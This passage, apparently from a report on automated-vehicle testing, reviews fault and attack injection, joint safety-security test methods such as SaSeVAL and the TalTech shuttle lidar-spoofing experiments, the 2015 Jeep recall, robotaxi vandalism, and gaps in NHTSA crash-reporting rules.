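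The comparison with random testing is less convincing. If 460 of the 295,200 faults are hazardous, 5,000 faults chosen at random from the same set should include about eight hazardous ones. The 5,000 random injections produced no hazards, but many of them used NVIDIA's software or introduced errors in a graphics processor, so they did not sample the same set. Jha and colleagues also counted any approach within 1 metre as a hazard. The median closest distance was 0.32 metres, so some of the 460 were probably near misses.

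### Fault injection and attack injection

The same tool can inject the effects of a fault or of an attack. *Validation Frameworks for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2020) includes a traffic sign altered by an attacker among the faults to test. *Attacks and Faults Injection in Self-Driving Agents on the Carla Simulator* (2022) describes tests of both kinds on one driving program, with only a few changes to its code. *AVFI* (2019), a fault injector, reports violations and accidents per kilometre and the time from a fault to the first violation, measures that would be equally useful for attacks.

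Testers do need different assumptions about what they inject:

| | Accidental fault | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Usually unrelated to the traffic | When the car is most vulnerable, if the attacker can tell |
| Coordination | Usually one fault, or several with a shared cause | Several changes chosen to work together |
| Persistence | Until the part recovers or a monitor responds | As long as the attacker can keep it up |

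Jha and colleagues' figures show how much timing matters. A fault picked at random from all 295,200 would have about a one in 640 chance of causing a hazard. An attacker who picked from the list of 561 would succeed 82 percent of the time, but would first have to break into the car's software. The list also shows where the software needs more protection against accidental faults, although the 82 percent is not a failure rate.

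The duration of errors matters because a car needs time to recover. In one test with NVIDIA's software, the car compensated for 30 consecutive throttle errors by braking. With Apollo, 30 consecutive errors led to a hazard because they came too late for the car to stop. A tester who injects only brief errors might conclude that the software is robust, even though an attacker could keep injecting them for longer.

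Researchers are extending attack injection to cars that exchange messages with other vehicles and roadside equipment. *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (2026) presents a simulator with 76 configurable attacks in nine groups. The simulator delivers false messages over a simulated network and lets the receiving cars react, so testers can also measure the effects on surrounding traffic.

### Awkward traffic for end-to-end models

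Recent work has extended the search to end-to-end models, which need realistic camera images. *Driving in Corner Case* (Geng, Du and colleagues, 2025) tested two such models, UniAD and VAD, on 500 segments of real traffic recorded by Waymo. The test platform runs each segment twice. In the first run, the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements while the model drives. The platform then considers 32 possible paths for one of those vehicles and selects a plausible, smooth one that would lead to an early collision. In the second run, the vehicle follows that path, while an image generator creates what the model's cameras would record.

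UniAD completed 86.7 percent of segments with the recorded traffic and 39.8 percent with the awkward vehicle. VAD's rate fell from 80.6 to 40.8 percent. The test involves no attacker, because the awkward vehicle only does things a careless driver might do, such as cutting in or braking suddenly.

The size of the drop may not carry over to real roads. UniAD's accuracy score for detecting objects was 37.9 on real images but only 18.5 on generated ones, so it perceived its surroundings much less accurately than usual. This affected both runs, but it probably mattered more when another vehicle came close. The models also updated their plans only twice a second, and a car at 50 km/h travels about 7 metres between updates. Geng and colleagues did not test whether a careful human could have avoided the collisions.

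Companies may be slow to adopt such systems. *From Research to Practice* (2026) reports that industry practitioners worried about the complexity of a platform with this two-run design but were interested in generating sensor data, particularly for lidar.

### What to ask about each failure

A developer with a list of failures needs to know whether chance could produce each one, whether a person could, and whether the car could have avoided it. For some of the failures above, the answers are roughly as follows:

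| Failure | By chance? | By a person? | Avoidable by the car? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits a pedestrian who steps off the kerb | Yes | Yes | Yes, by watching the pavement |
| Another vehicle hits it from behind | Yes | Yes | Often not |
| Stops for boxes beside the lane | Yes | Yes, easily | Yes |
| One wrong throttle command just as a car cuts in | Very rarely | Only with access to the software | Perhaps, with a check on the command |
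| Collides with the awkward vehicle in the tests by Geng and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Unknown |

Kim and colleagues count it as a bug when a car does not try to escape a vehicle approaching from behind or from the side. Four of the 30 bugs they report in driving software are of this kind. They argue correctly that an attacker could exploit these bugs, but someone willing to ram a car does not need a software flaw to do it. The finding is still useful because it shows that the software detected the approaching vehicle and did nothing, when in some cases it could have moved away.

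A search for dangerous situations should judge collisions by whether the car could have avoided them, not by who was to blame. A pedestrian who deliberately walks into the road is at fault, but the car should still brake if it can. A search that excludes every collision caused by someone else will also exclude most attacks.

### Why a count is not a risk

DriveFuzz found an average of 19 failures in six hours of testing Autoware. When Kim and colleagues switched off the driving score and varied the scenes blindly, it found 10. Autoware was the same in both tests, so its risk on the road had not changed. All 19 failures came from three bugs, and the researchers had started from a scene that had already revealed one of them.

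Other counts vary just as much. In *LawBreaker*, Sun reports that a search of Apollo found 14 kinds of traffic-law violation and 173 test cases that caused accidents, and either number could summarise the search. *VioHawk* (2024) reproduced 3.1 to 13.3 times as many violations as existing tools on a set of 42 known scenarios. A manufacturer that switched to a better tool could therefore find many more failures in a car that was no less safe than before.

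To estimate risk, engineers also need to know how often each situation occurs. Suppose one search finds a single failure, in a situation that a car meets every ten hours and handles wrongly once in 10,000 times. The car then fails this way once per 100,000 hours. Another search finds 50 failures, each in a different situation that occurs once in a billion hours and that the car always handles wrongly. Together they cause one failure per 20 million hours, so the single failure is 200 times as important. This calculation applies only if nobody creates the situations on purpose.

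A search that finds no vulnerabilities is also weak evidence that a planner has none. Wan and colleagues note that PlanFuzz cannot prove a planner is free of vulnerabilities, because the search may stop too early or never include the kind of road that would expose them.

Counts are more useful for comparing two versions of the same software, if the tool, the starting scenes and the computing time stay the same. Lee also describes a form of adaptive stress testing that looks for failures that occur in one system but not another, which would suit a check after a software update. In *Neural Network Guided Evolutionary Fuzzing for Finding Traffic Violations of Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), retraining a driving program on the violations found by a search reduced the number found afterwards. The retrained program may only have learned to handle the kinds of scene that this tool produces, so developers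 should repeat the test with a different search tool before concluding that the car has become safer.

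## Test campaigns that cover safety and security together

A joint campaign tests a vehicle on the same manoeuvres with and without an attack and judges both by the same outcomes, such as collisions. Malayjerdi, Roberts and colleagues (2022) did this with a simulated driverless shuttle in *Combined Safety and Cybersecurity Testing Methodology for Autonomous Driving Algorithms*. Without an attack, the shuttle completed only 44 percent of its overtaking manoeuvres safely. A team that tested it only under attack could have blamed the attack for failures that also happen without one.

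Testing safety and security together also reveals conflicts between them. For example, cutting off a hacked camera may be the right response when the car is parked but dangerous at 70 km/h.

### From joint analysis to a test

Engineers can carry out a HARA and a TARA separately and then compare the results. Three other methods add deliberate causes to an existing kind of safety analysis.

SAHARA (security-aware hazard analysis and risk assessment) extends the HARA to cover security threats. Analysts look for threats with STRIDE, a Microsoft checklist of six threat types, including false identities, tampering and denial of service. They give each threat a security level from 0 to 4, based on the tools and knowledge an attacker would need and the harm the threat could do. Threats that could endanger life then go into the HARA and receive safety goals. Testers can reproduce one of these threats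 to check whether the car still meets its goal. However, a HARA requires an exposure rating, and driving data cannot supply one for a deliberate act.

FMVEA (failure modes, vulnerabilities and effects analysis) extends a table that safety engineers have long used to list how each component can fail and what happens next. It adds the ways someone could make the component misbehave and the weaknesses that would let them. For example, a memory fault or an intruder could make a camera keep sending an old image, and the vehicle would miss a stop sign in both cases. One test that freezes the image can therefore cover both causes, as long as the tester also freezes it at the worst possible moment. FMVEA examines components one at a time, so it can overlook combinations of failures or attacks.

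STPA (system-theoretic process analysis) starts from commands instead of components. Analysts ask when a command would be dangerous if it were missing, unwanted, badly timed or of the wrong duration. The security versions, such as STPA-Sec, also ask how a person could cause this. If the dangerous case is "the planner does not order braking before the stop line", the test passes when the car stops at the line, and each possible cause becomes a test condition. The method can therefore cover cases where no part has failed, such as a sticker on a sign. But STPA does not estimate likelihood, so testers need another way to decide which cases to run first.

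Fraunhofer IEM, a German research institute, generates tests automatically from combined HARA and TARA results. Its method finds the smallest combinations of faults and attacks that should lead to a hazard, then tests whether fewer events are enough. Suppose the analysis concludes that an emergency braking system fails only if the radar breaks and someone also tampers with the camera data. If the car fails to brake after the tampering alone, some safeguard isn't working as intended. A combination of n events has 2ⁿ − 2 smaller combinations to check, so a pair has two and a set of four has 14. The analysis can miss combinations if it models the car incorrectly, for example by treating the two sensors as independent when one object can deceive both.

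### One threat, from rating to verdict

*SaSeVAL* (Wolschke, Sangchoolie and colleagues, 2021) shows how to derive the pass criteria of a security test from a hazard rating. In its main example, a car driving itself approaches roadworks, a roadside unit sends a radio warning, and the car should return control to the driver in time.

| Step | Entry |
|---|---|
| Failure | No warning, and the car does not return control |
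| Rating | S3, E3 and C3, which gives ASIL C |
| Safety goal | Avoid an ineffective warning without returning control to the driver |
| Threat | Someone overloads the communication system to disrupt the service |
| Situation | The car is approaching the roadworks |
| Expected measure | A counter for broken messages |
| The attack succeeds if | The service shuts down |
| The attack fails if | The car identifies the unwanted sender and changes frequency |

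Severity is S3 because the car could kill roadworkers. Controllability is C3 because the driver is not expected to watch the road while the car drives itself.

Wolschke and colleagues applied eight failure words, such as "no", "too late" and "inverted", to three warning functions. This gave six safety goals and 29 ratings, nine of which were ASIL C or D. They then combined the goals with types of attack to write 23 attack descriptions. As a check in the other direction, the tester goes through a library of threats and either writes a test for each one or explains why it doesn't apply.

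They say this makes the security testing complete, but it covers only the functions they analysed and the threats in the library, so the tests would leave out an altered road sign if nobody had listed it. Looking from both directions is still a good way to find gaps. It led them to an attack that encryption and authentication do not prevent, in which someone replays genuine warnings from another place.

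The pass criteria have a weakness. They describe what happens to the warning service, whereas the safety goal is about the driver getting control back. A joint verdict needs both:

| | Driver regains control in time | Driver does not |
|---|---|---|
| Service keeps running | Pass | Safety failure |
| Service shuts down | Security failure with a safe fallback | Failure of both |

The car could identify the sender correctly and still return control to the driver too late. Suppose it is travelling at 100 km/h, the warning should arrive 500 metres before the roadworks, and the driver needs ten seconds to take over. The car travels 278 metres during the handover, which leaves eight seconds to notice the attack, without allowing any distance for braking. In ISO 26262, such a limit is called the fault tolerant time interval. Wolschke and colleagues mention it but mostly specify situations instead,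 because reaction times can be hard to determine. A tester still needs to set a time, because otherwise two laboratories could reach opposite verdicts on the same car.

They also recommend investigating attacks that fail. A dedicated safeguard may have stopped the attack, or the car's configuration may have happened to block it, and an attacker might get around either.

Wolschke and colleagues did not run these tests, because they wrote the descriptions before the system and its test equipment were ready. The example shows how to specify a joint test, but not how a car would perform in one.

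### An overtaking shuttle

Malayjerdi and colleagues ran a test campaign for iseAuto, a small shuttle built at Tallinn University of Technology (TalTech). The shuttle uses the Autoware.ai driving software and a path planner called OpenPlanner. They reproduced the shuttle and its surroundings in the CARLA simulator.

The testers first choose a manoeuvre, agree on which outcomes count as unsafe, and measure how the vehicle performs without an attack. They choose an attack only after this, and then repeat the drives with it. Finally, they try a few of these drives on the real vehicle.

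In each drive, the shuttle had to overtake a slower vehicle. A drive counted as unsafe if the shuttle hit the other vehicle, came within half a metre of it or made an emergency stop, and as unfinished if it took more than 40 seconds. After a first round of 300 drives, the team chose 15 combinations of starting distance and speed and simulated each one 50 times. Both vehicles moved slowly, the shuttle at up to 22 km/h and the other at 4 to 9 km/h.

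Of these 750 drives, 43.9 percent succeeded and 20.4 percent ended in a collision. The paper states that 66.1 percent were safety violations, but the figures in its table, including unfinished drives, add up to 56.1 percent. Success rates ranged from 10 percent in one combination to 86 percent in another.

The team picked those two extremes for the security tests, in which a roadside device added false points to the shuttle's lidar data. They varied four properties of the attack at three levels each. Testing all 81 combinations 50 times would have taken 4,050 drives per scenario, so they used a standard statistical design that needs only nine combinations. Nine are just enough to estimate the separate effect of each property, so the team could not use this design to detect whether two properties are harmful only together.

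| Outcome | Reliable scenario, no attack | Reliable scenario, attack | Unreliable scenario, no attack | Unreliable scenario, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 86% | 27.8% | 10% | 7.3% |
| Collision | 4% | 34.2% | 18% | 22.0% |
| Within half a metre | 0% | 22.4% | 40% | 35.3% |
| Emergency braking | 6% | 13.1% | 14% | 22.0% |
| Not finished | 4% | 2.4% | 18% | 13.3% |

The last column differs from the averages in the paper because it leaves out three of the paper's nine rows for the unreliable scenario. Those rows contain only zeros, for success as well as every kind of failure, which is impossible if the shuttle drove at all, so they are probably missing data. Collisions average 22.0 percent without them. The published average, which includes them, is 14.7 percent and would suggest that the attack made the shuttle safer.

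In the reliable scenario, the attack clearly caused most of the failures. In the unreliable one, the increase in collisions from 18 to 22 percent could easily be chance, since the first figure comes from only 50 drives. Drawing either conclusion required drives without the attack for comparison. Malayjerdi and colleagues also point out that an attack's effect is hard to interpret when the software already fails so often.

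The team then traced the failures through the software. The shuttle treated the false points as an object on its left, ruled out the paths on that side, and cut in to the right too early, towards the vehicle it was overtaking. Many of the ordinary collisions also happened while the shuttle was cutting in. The team attributed these to the planner not predicting where the other vehicle would be, so better prediction should help in both cases.

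When the shuttle tilts in a turn, its lidar can register the ground as an obstacle, which makes the shuttle brake unnecessarily. The team thought false lidar points would probably make this worse. Another repair, filtering out more points, would reduce both problems but could also remove real objects in normal driving.

The team made only five drives with the real shuttle. All went past a parked car, because the team judged a moving one too dangerous. Two drives were made without an attack and two with one. In each pair, one drive succeeded, while the other came within 42 centimetres of the car without the attack and 38 centimetres with it. The fifth drive, with an adjusted attack, came within 32 centimetres. Five drives are too few to attribute these differences to the attack, but they confirm that the shuttle could get too close without one.

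The team sent the results to OpenPlanner's developers, who agreed that the software was still under development and said it was novel to receive security and safety results together.

### How a disturbance spreads through the software

Roberts (2025) continued this work in a doctoral thesis, *Cybersecurity Testing and Attack Propagation Analysis of Autonomous Driving Software*. The largest experiment, also reported in a paper at the 2025 SEAMS software engineering conference, examined the effects of disturbing the steering angle sensor. The attacker adds noise without knowing how the sensor works, so the disturbance resembles ordinary electrical interference, which makes the experiment useful to safety engineers too.

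Roberts and colleagues simulated about 1,900 drives, 100 for each combination of manoeuvre and noise level. These are the results for the weakest and strongest noise:

| Manoeuvre | Failed drives, no noise | Failed drives, weakest noise | Failed drives, strongest noise | Position lost, strongest noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road, noise for 10 m | 0% | 0% | 30% | 12% |
| Straight road, noise for 20 m | 0% | 0% | 42% | 14% |
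| Overtaking | 0% | 7% | 33% | 28% |
| Turning left at a junction | 0% | 8% | 25% | 22% |

The error spread from the steering to unrelated parts of the software. Wrong angle readings made the steering correct itself back and forth. They also disturbed the software's estimate of the vehicle's position, which jumped or failed completely. The planner then evaluated possible paths from the wrong position and switched between them. On the straight road, the vehicle normally stayed within 0.1 metres of its path, but with the strongest noise it strayed by as much as 8.3 metres.

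A component-level test of the steering sensor would have measured only the first of these steps. It also would not have shown the effect of the manoeuvre. The weakest noise caused no failures on a straight road but eight in 100 at the junction.

The thesis partly obscures this result by concluding that the vehicle is less sensitive to noise at the junction. It bases this on the correlation between failures and noise level, which was 0.99 for the shorter disturbance on the straight road and 0.84 for the junction. But correlation measures how closely the results follow a straight line, not how many failures there are. At the junction, failures rose quickly to 19 percent and then levelled off at 25 percent, which lowers the correlation. For safety purposes, a vehicle that starts failing at the weakest noise is more sensitive.

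Roberts also criticises security tests that report only whether an attack worked, since developers need to know what went wrong and in which part of the software. An earlier experiment in the thesis illustrates the problem. It delayed the position data that the planner received during overtaking, with these results:

| Delay | Successful drives | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.6% | 4.6% |
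| 0.3 seconds | 51% | 20% |
| 0.6 seconds | 47% | 21% |
| 1 second | 29% | 41% |

Even the shortest delay came with about four times as many collisions as no delay, though Roberts, judging mainly by success rate, describes the effect of the shorter delays as minimal. The outcomes without a delay add up to only about 90 percent, so the real increase may be smaller. But even if all the missing drives were collisions, the rate would have risen from about 15 percent without a delay to about 20 percent with the shortest one.

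For the steering sensor, Roberts considered defences at three levels. The lowest-level controller cannot tell a false reading from a real one, and the computer above it has little processing power to spare. A backup for the main driving software is expensive and does not help if it relies on the same sensor. Roberts therefore recommends comparing the readings with a physical model. A vehicle's rate of turn is roughly v × tan(δ)/L, where v is its speed, δ the steering angle and L the distance between its axles. For example, at 5 metres a second, with 2.5 metres between the axles, a steering angle of 5 degrees should turn the vehicle by about 10 degrees a second. If the motion sensors show it going straight, the check has found a problem, whether a fault or an attack caused it. An attacker who can also falsify the motion data could still defeat the check.

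### Testing cars from the outside

The TalTech team could inspect its shuttle's software. An independent laboratory usually has to treat a commercial car as a black box, and it cannot safely attack one in traffic. Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2021) propose a way around this in *Black-Box Testing for Security-Informed Safety of Automated Driving Systems*, and VALU3S's *Assessment of cybersecurity-informed safety*, an entry in a European project's repository of test methods, sets it out in four steps:

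1. Identify a class of feature that several manufacturers offer, such as automated lane keeping, so that the results are comparable.
2. Choose attacks that suit the car's sensors, carry them out on a test track and record how the car reacts.
3. Combine the recorded reaction with dangerous traffic situations in a simulator.
4. Check the coverage, add tests if necessary and decide whether the car meets the safety criterion.

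Suppose an attack makes a car on an empty track brake hard from 90 km/h. The track test alone cannot show whether this is dangerous. In the simulator, a second car can follow at the same speed, with a driver who reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes equally hard. It needs a gap of at least 37.5 metres (25 m/s × 1.5 s) to avoid a collision. The tester can try many gaps without repeating the attack, then confirm the critical ones on the track with soft targets.

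VALU3S lists two limits. Nobody has proved that the simulation is valid, and there is no method yet for recording a car's reaction in a form that the simulator can use. The second limit is more serious because the whole approach depends on these recordings. A recording from an empty track contains only what the car did there. In traffic, the car would also detect the vehicles around it and might brake less or change lane, so replaying the recording turns a closed-loop test into an open-loop one. To avoid that, the laboratory would need a model of how the car behaves after an attack, which is hard to build without access to the car's internals.

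The approach is still a reasonable way to decide which physical tests are worth their cost. Skoglund and colleagues intend the simulation to be used for selecting a representative set of certification tests. The final verdict should be based on the physical tests.

A related VALU3S method, *Simulation-Based Fault and Attack Injection at System-level*, uses one library of faults and attacks and one set of driving scenarios for both safety and security tests. Sharing the scenarios makes the results easier to compare.

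### When a security response is unsafe

A common security response is to shut down or isolate the compromised part. In an office network, that may mean losing a few hours of work, but in a car the part may be the front camera. If the camera takes two seconds to restart, a car moving at 70 km/h travels 39 metres without it.

Doing nothing is no better. Roberts cites a warning from the EU agency ENISA that responding to a serious attack could take days or even weeks. Until an update arrives, the car must either keep using a compromised part or do without it.

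Hamad, Roberts and colleagues developed REACT, a system that lets the car choose a response itself. It calculates the impact of an attack as a weighted sum:

I = w_S·S + w_F·F + w_O·O + w_P·P + w_E·E

The first four scores are for safety, financial, operational and privacy harm, as in HEAVENS, and each can be 0, 1, 10 or 100. E stands for the car's circumstances, which in the prototype means only its speed. E is 0 below 30 km/h, 1 up to 50 km/h, 10 up to 75 km/h and 100 above that. With equal weights, an attack that scores 10 for safety and 0 for the other harms has an impact of 10 in a parked car and 110 at motorway speed.

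Researchers tested REACT on an attack that misled the front camera of a car travelling at 70 km/h, and on a data leak from the entertainment system of a parked car. One selection method chose the response with the greatest benefit, which for the camera attack was switching the car to a safe mode. Another chose the response with the lowest cost, and a third used a combined score. The researchers advised against using the third method automatically because it could select a response that cost more than the attack.

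These tests ran on a small computer that was not controlling a vehicle, and experts estimated the drawbacks and benefits of each response. The tests show that a car could choose a response quickly, but nobody has tested whether the response would make it safer. Estimates of the drawbacks should also account for the car's speed, because a restart that is harmless in a car park could cause a crash on a motorway. A joint campaign could measure this by triggering each response at several speeds, with and without a real attack. The runs without an attack are important because, in a false alarm, the response may be the only danger the car faces.

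Some conflicts do not involve a change in speed. The second example by Wolschke and colleagues is a car that opens with a smartphone. Its safety goals include keeping the car closed, rated ASIL D, and ensuring it can be opened, rated ASIL A. Rejecting every doubtful request helps meet the first goal but works against the second, so a car that never opens would score best on a test made up only of break-in attempts.

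### Stable software and fast updates

Safety engineers prefer software that doesn't change, because any change could invalidate earlier tests, while security engineers want to repair a weakness before someone exploits it. Delaying a repair leaves cars exposed, but releasing it untested could introduce a new hazard into the whole fleet overnight.

Automated joint tests can reduce this conflict. A simulated drive took Malayjerdi and colleagues about 100 seconds on one desktop computer. At that rate, repeating 750 drives without an attack and 900 with one would take about 46 hours. Testing 100 manoeuvres this way would take 191 days on one computer but less than two days on 100, so simulation need not delay an urgent repair by much. Track tests and official approval are slower, so a manufacturer could release a repair after the simulated tests and limit the cars' speed or operating area until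 the track tests are complete. That would work only where the law allows it and the repair affects a small, well-separated part of the software.

### Different pass marks

Safety and security teams can reach opposite conclusions from the same drives, because safety teams look at the average failure rate and security teams look at the worst condition an attacker could choose. In the reliable overtaking scenario, the attack caused collisions in 34.2 percent of drives on average, but the rate for individual combinations ranged from 4 to 54 percent. An attacker who knew the results would choose the combination with the 54 percent rate. That rate comes from only 50 drives and is the highest of nine combinations, so it may be partly due to chance, and the team should repeat that combination before relying on the result.

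The teams may also differ on whether to judge the collision rate itself or how much an attack changes it. In the unreliable scenario, the attack made little difference to the number of collisions. A security test that measured only this difference could pass the shuttle, even though it crashed in 18 percent of the drives without an attack.

A sensible joint rule would require the car to meet one limit when driving without an attack and another under the worst attack tested. The report should also give the difference between the two rates, which helps developers decide whether to repair the driving software in general or protect it from a particular kind of input. This would partly answer Curran and colleagues' question about which measures could demonstrate a new attack and its real effect on safety at the same time.

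### One team or two?

The TalTech results are a good reason to test safety and security together. The security results would have been misleading without the safety baseline, and some repairs would help with both kinds of problem. Roberts adds that security researchers mostly work apart from the people who write driving software and check its safety. A single team would also be less likely to assume that someone else is testing for altered road signs.

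But a single team might look only for attacks that lead to hazards it already knows about. Wolschke and colleagues acknowledge that some harmful outcomes don't appear in a HARA because they result from malice, not a fault. For example, a HARA might treat a robotaxi's controlled stop as safe. An attacker who stopped hundreds of robotaxis at once could block a city's ambulances, and an analysis of one vehicle at a time would probably miss this.

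Testers who know the intended safeguards may also concentrate on those and miss a way around them. Another, practical reason for separating safety and security testing is that safety evidence has to reach many suppliers and assessors, while the details of an unrepaired weakness should stay with as few people as possible.

It is probably better to keep the safety and security teams separate but have them share tests. Each team would do its own analysis, and the two would then compare hazards with threats, as Wolschke and colleagues describe. They would use the same scenarios, baseline drives and definitions of an unsafe outcome, and rerun all the tests whenever either team changed the software. The security team should also have time to test attacks that are not derived from any safety goal.

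Somebody must still be responsible for the final decision. In a licentiate thesis, Skoglund proposes a pattern for a safety argument that covers safety, security and the overlap between them, with an independent agency assessing the evidence. A camera restart at 70 km/h would belong in the overlap, since the security team could count it as a successful response and the safety team might never have tested it.

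## Records from vehicles in service

Outside research, people have mostly interfered with robotaxis by blocking, vandalising or burning them. Two researchers carried out the best-known remote takeover of a car on the road, the 2015 Jeep demonstration, and that car had a human driver. Official documents and news coverage offer little evidence of subtler interference outside research. But American companies do not have to report most kinds of interference, and a crash caused by a tampered sign could easily look like an ordinary software error.

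### The Jeep recall

In July 2015, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek showed that they could control a Jeep Cherokee over the mobile phone network by getting in through its Uconnect radio. According to CERT Coordination Center's *Fiat Chrysler Automobiles UConnect allows a vehicle to be remotely controlled* (2015), they could disable the transmission and, at lower speeds, stop the engine, apply the brakes suddenly or disable them. They could turn the steering wheel only when the Jeep was in reverse. CERT Coordination Center warned that such an attack could kill someone.

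Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles because of a software vulnerability. In FCA US's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 15V-461* (2017), the company said it had not determined that the vulnerability was legally a defect, but was recalling the cars to protect its customers. It also had to estimate the percentage of cars with the defect, and entered 1 percent. Such an estimate makes sense for a part that fails in only some cars, but it suits a security flaw badly because cars running the same vulnerable software generally share the flaw.

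NHTSA then opened an inquiry into the recall. In the opening document's table of evidence of harm, the agency entered zero for complaints, crashes, fires, injuries and deaths. The only evidence it listed was the researchers' demonstration, entered as a one under "other", so a regulator that waited for accidents would have had no reason to act.

The inquiry also covered other carmakers that used radios from the same supplier, Harman. It closed in January 2016, and Fortune (2016) reported that regulators found only Fiat Chrysler's cars affected. Audi and Bentley systems had several layers of security and separate communication channels. Fortune (2015) reported that Fiat Chrysler had recalled another 7,810 sport utility vehicles over their radio software and was not aware of any injuries from hacking.

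The company had two ways to close the hole, and they worked at very different speeds. On July 22, 2015, the mobile network operator blocked long-range access to all the cars at once. What remained, according to FCA US, was a risk from within about 30 metres, and only for the roughly 3 percent of owners who subscribed to a mobile hotspot. The permanent repair was a software update that owners installed from a USB drive or got from a dealer. FCA US's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017) lists how many cars had received it:

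| Report submitted | Cars repaired | Share of the recall |
|---|---|---|
| April 2016 | 1,058,533 | 75% |
| July 2016 | 1,134,759 | 80% |
| October 2016 | 1,359,882 | 96% |
| July 2017 | 1,397,612 | 99% |

Nine months after the demonstration, a quarter of the cars still had the vulnerable software. The operator's block protected them remotely, but it would not have helped with a flaw in how a camera reads signs, which only new software or hardware can fix. A robotaxi company can respond more easily than Fiat Chrysler could, because it runs its own fleet and can update or withdraw the cars itself.

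Fiat Chrysler stated in 2015 that it knew of no real-world case of anyone unlawfully hacking one of its vehicles remotely. The statement covers only what the company knew, and the company had an interest in reporting no cases, but no evidence from the inquiry contradicts it.

### Cones, eggs and fires

In the summer of 2023, protesters in San Francisco began stopping Waymo and Cruise robotaxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. In a similar case in Denver in autumn 2026, a man pulled in front of Waymos, set cones on the road so that they could not leave, and threw eggs at them (Tangermann, 2026, *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones*). *Man has trapped Waymos in cones and egged them 30+ times* (Police1, 2026) reports that he had done this more than 30 times by late November. His motive is unknown, but his car is registered to a company that supplies cars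 to drivers for Lyft, a competitor of Waymo.

A Waymo representative put the total cost at roughly $2,000. The district attorney's office first said that there had been no damage and therefore no crime. It later said that it was collecting evidence of damage and looking for a legal way to stop him.

Averaging the eggings over the whole fleet's mileage gives a misleadingly low risk for the streets where they happen. Waymo's cars drive about 4 million miles a week, according to Stumpf in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*. That is 48 million miles over 12 weeks, or one egging every 1.6 million miles. All of the eggings happened in Denver, and police believe one man is responsible. The average is far too low for the streets where he operates and too high for a city he has never visited, and it could fall to zero or double next month depending on what he decides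 to do.

The car detects the cones correctly and treats the space behind them as closed, as it should at real roadworks. Better detection would not help, and a car that learned to ignore cones might drive into a trench. A human driver in the same position would get out and move the cones. A tester could usefully measure how long the car takes to get moving again, with or without help from the company's remote staff.

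Other attacks have been more violent. Tangermann mentions earlier cases of people setting robotaxis on fire during riots, slashing their tyres or covering them in graffiti. In July 2026, Los Angeles police arrested a man after a bystander filmed an attack on a Waymo in East Hollywood, according to *LAPD Arrests Alleged Vandal of Hollywood Waymo* (2026).

These attacks are more serious when someone is in the car. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) describes a passenger in San Francisco who was helpless and in grave danger while people vandalised the vehicle. Stopping for a person in the road is right in almost any safety analysis, but much less clearly so when that person is attacking the car, because the passenger cannot drive away. The car cannot push through a crowd either, so any better response has to include avoiding the crowd earlier, locking the doors,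 and having staff call the police quickly.

### Too many cars in one place

Attackers can also misuse the booking service without touching a car. In 2025, Riley Walz, a San Francisco programmer known for pranks, said about 50 people had ordered Waymos to the same dead-end street at the same time. Every car worked correctly, so a test of one car could not have revealed the problem.

Waymos can also make traffic worse without a prank. Barmann reports that they did so in San Francisco on July 4, 2026, and that Mayor Daniel Lurie contacted the state about what could be done. A limit on how many cars Waymo sends to one block would help in both cases.

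### Intrusions and adversarial inputs

A remote break-in to a driverless fleet would be far more serious than any of this, since one intruder might reach every car. A news search in December 2026 found no such case. One search isn't enough to show that it has never happened, and a company might not announce an intrusion it had contained.

The recall documents and news stories above do not attribute any crash to an adversarial input either. They are a small sample, and they leave out the best place to look, the written narratives in the thousands of crash reports that companies have sent to regulators. Until somebody has checked those narratives for adversarial inputs, "no known case" means only that no case has become widely known.

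### What companies must report

In the United States, the main source of such narratives is an order that requires companies to report certain crashes. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect in June 2025. It applies to crashes on public roads in which the automated system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. A crash means a physical impact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage or injury. Companies must report the most serious crashes within five days and include many others in a report due by the middle of the following month.

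Applied to some deliberate acts against a robotaxi, and assuming no airbag or tow truck is involved, the rules work out like this:

| What happens | Report required? |
|---|---|
| Cones trap the car, and nothing touches it | No |
| The car runs an altered stop sign and hits nothing | No |
| The car brakes for a false object, another car hits it from behind, nobody is hurt, and the damage is $600 | No |
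| The same, with $3,000 of damage | Yes, the following month |
| The car runs an altered stop sign and hits a cyclist | Yes, within five days |

The first successful attacks of a new kind would probably fall in the upper rows, because most missed stop signs do not end in a collision. Researchers who tamper with a sign count every missed stop. Under the federal rules, an attacker could cause dozens of missed stops before a company had to report one. NHTSA says it also considers other information, including incidents without a crash, but the order does not require companies to send it.

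Companies also have no obvious place to record an attack. NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* (2025) defines the data fields in use before the June 2025 change. The first 90 cover the vehicle, its software version, the road, the light, the weather and what the vehicle hit, and none is for deliberate interference. The closest is an option for lane markings that were "missing, degraded, or otherwise altered", which would put deliberately altered markings in the same category as worn ones. According to the California DMV, the state's template for collision reports refers companies to the same federal definitions, so the state's records are unlikely to be much better on this point.

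A company that knew about tampering could describe it in the narrative. But it can ask NHTSA to withhold three items from the public as confidential business information: the version of the automated system, whether the car was within its ODD, and any part of the narrative. An outside researcher looking for signs of an attack would want these items most. Consumer Reports objected in comments to the government that this can hide critical details of a crash. NHTSA still sees the full text, and it is reasonable to keep a weakness secret until it is repaired, but neither point justifies permanent redaction on commercial grounds.

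In its *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026), NHTSA says it collects the reports to find safety defects and asks for permission to continue for three more years. The agency recently cut the number of fields and estimates that companies will spend 19,208 hours a year on the reports, down from 31,319. It also dropped the monthly report in which a company confirmed that it had nothing to report.

Adding one more field, with the options "yes", "no" and "unknown", would take little effort, though the answers would be unreliable at first. NHTSA acknowledges that companies sometimes confused automated driving systems with Level 2 driver assistance in earlier reports, and telling those apart is much easier than determining whether somebody tampered with a sign. Even poor answers would give investigators a list of crashes to start from.

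### Could the logs reveal an attack?

A robotaxi records far more data than its operator has to report, and some attacks, such as the lidar attack by Sato and colleagues, would be visible in that data. A sticker on a stop sign should appear in the camera images, but somebody has to look for it. An engineer who sees only that the detector missed a sign may classify the miss as an ordinary perception error and retrain the model without checking for an attack.

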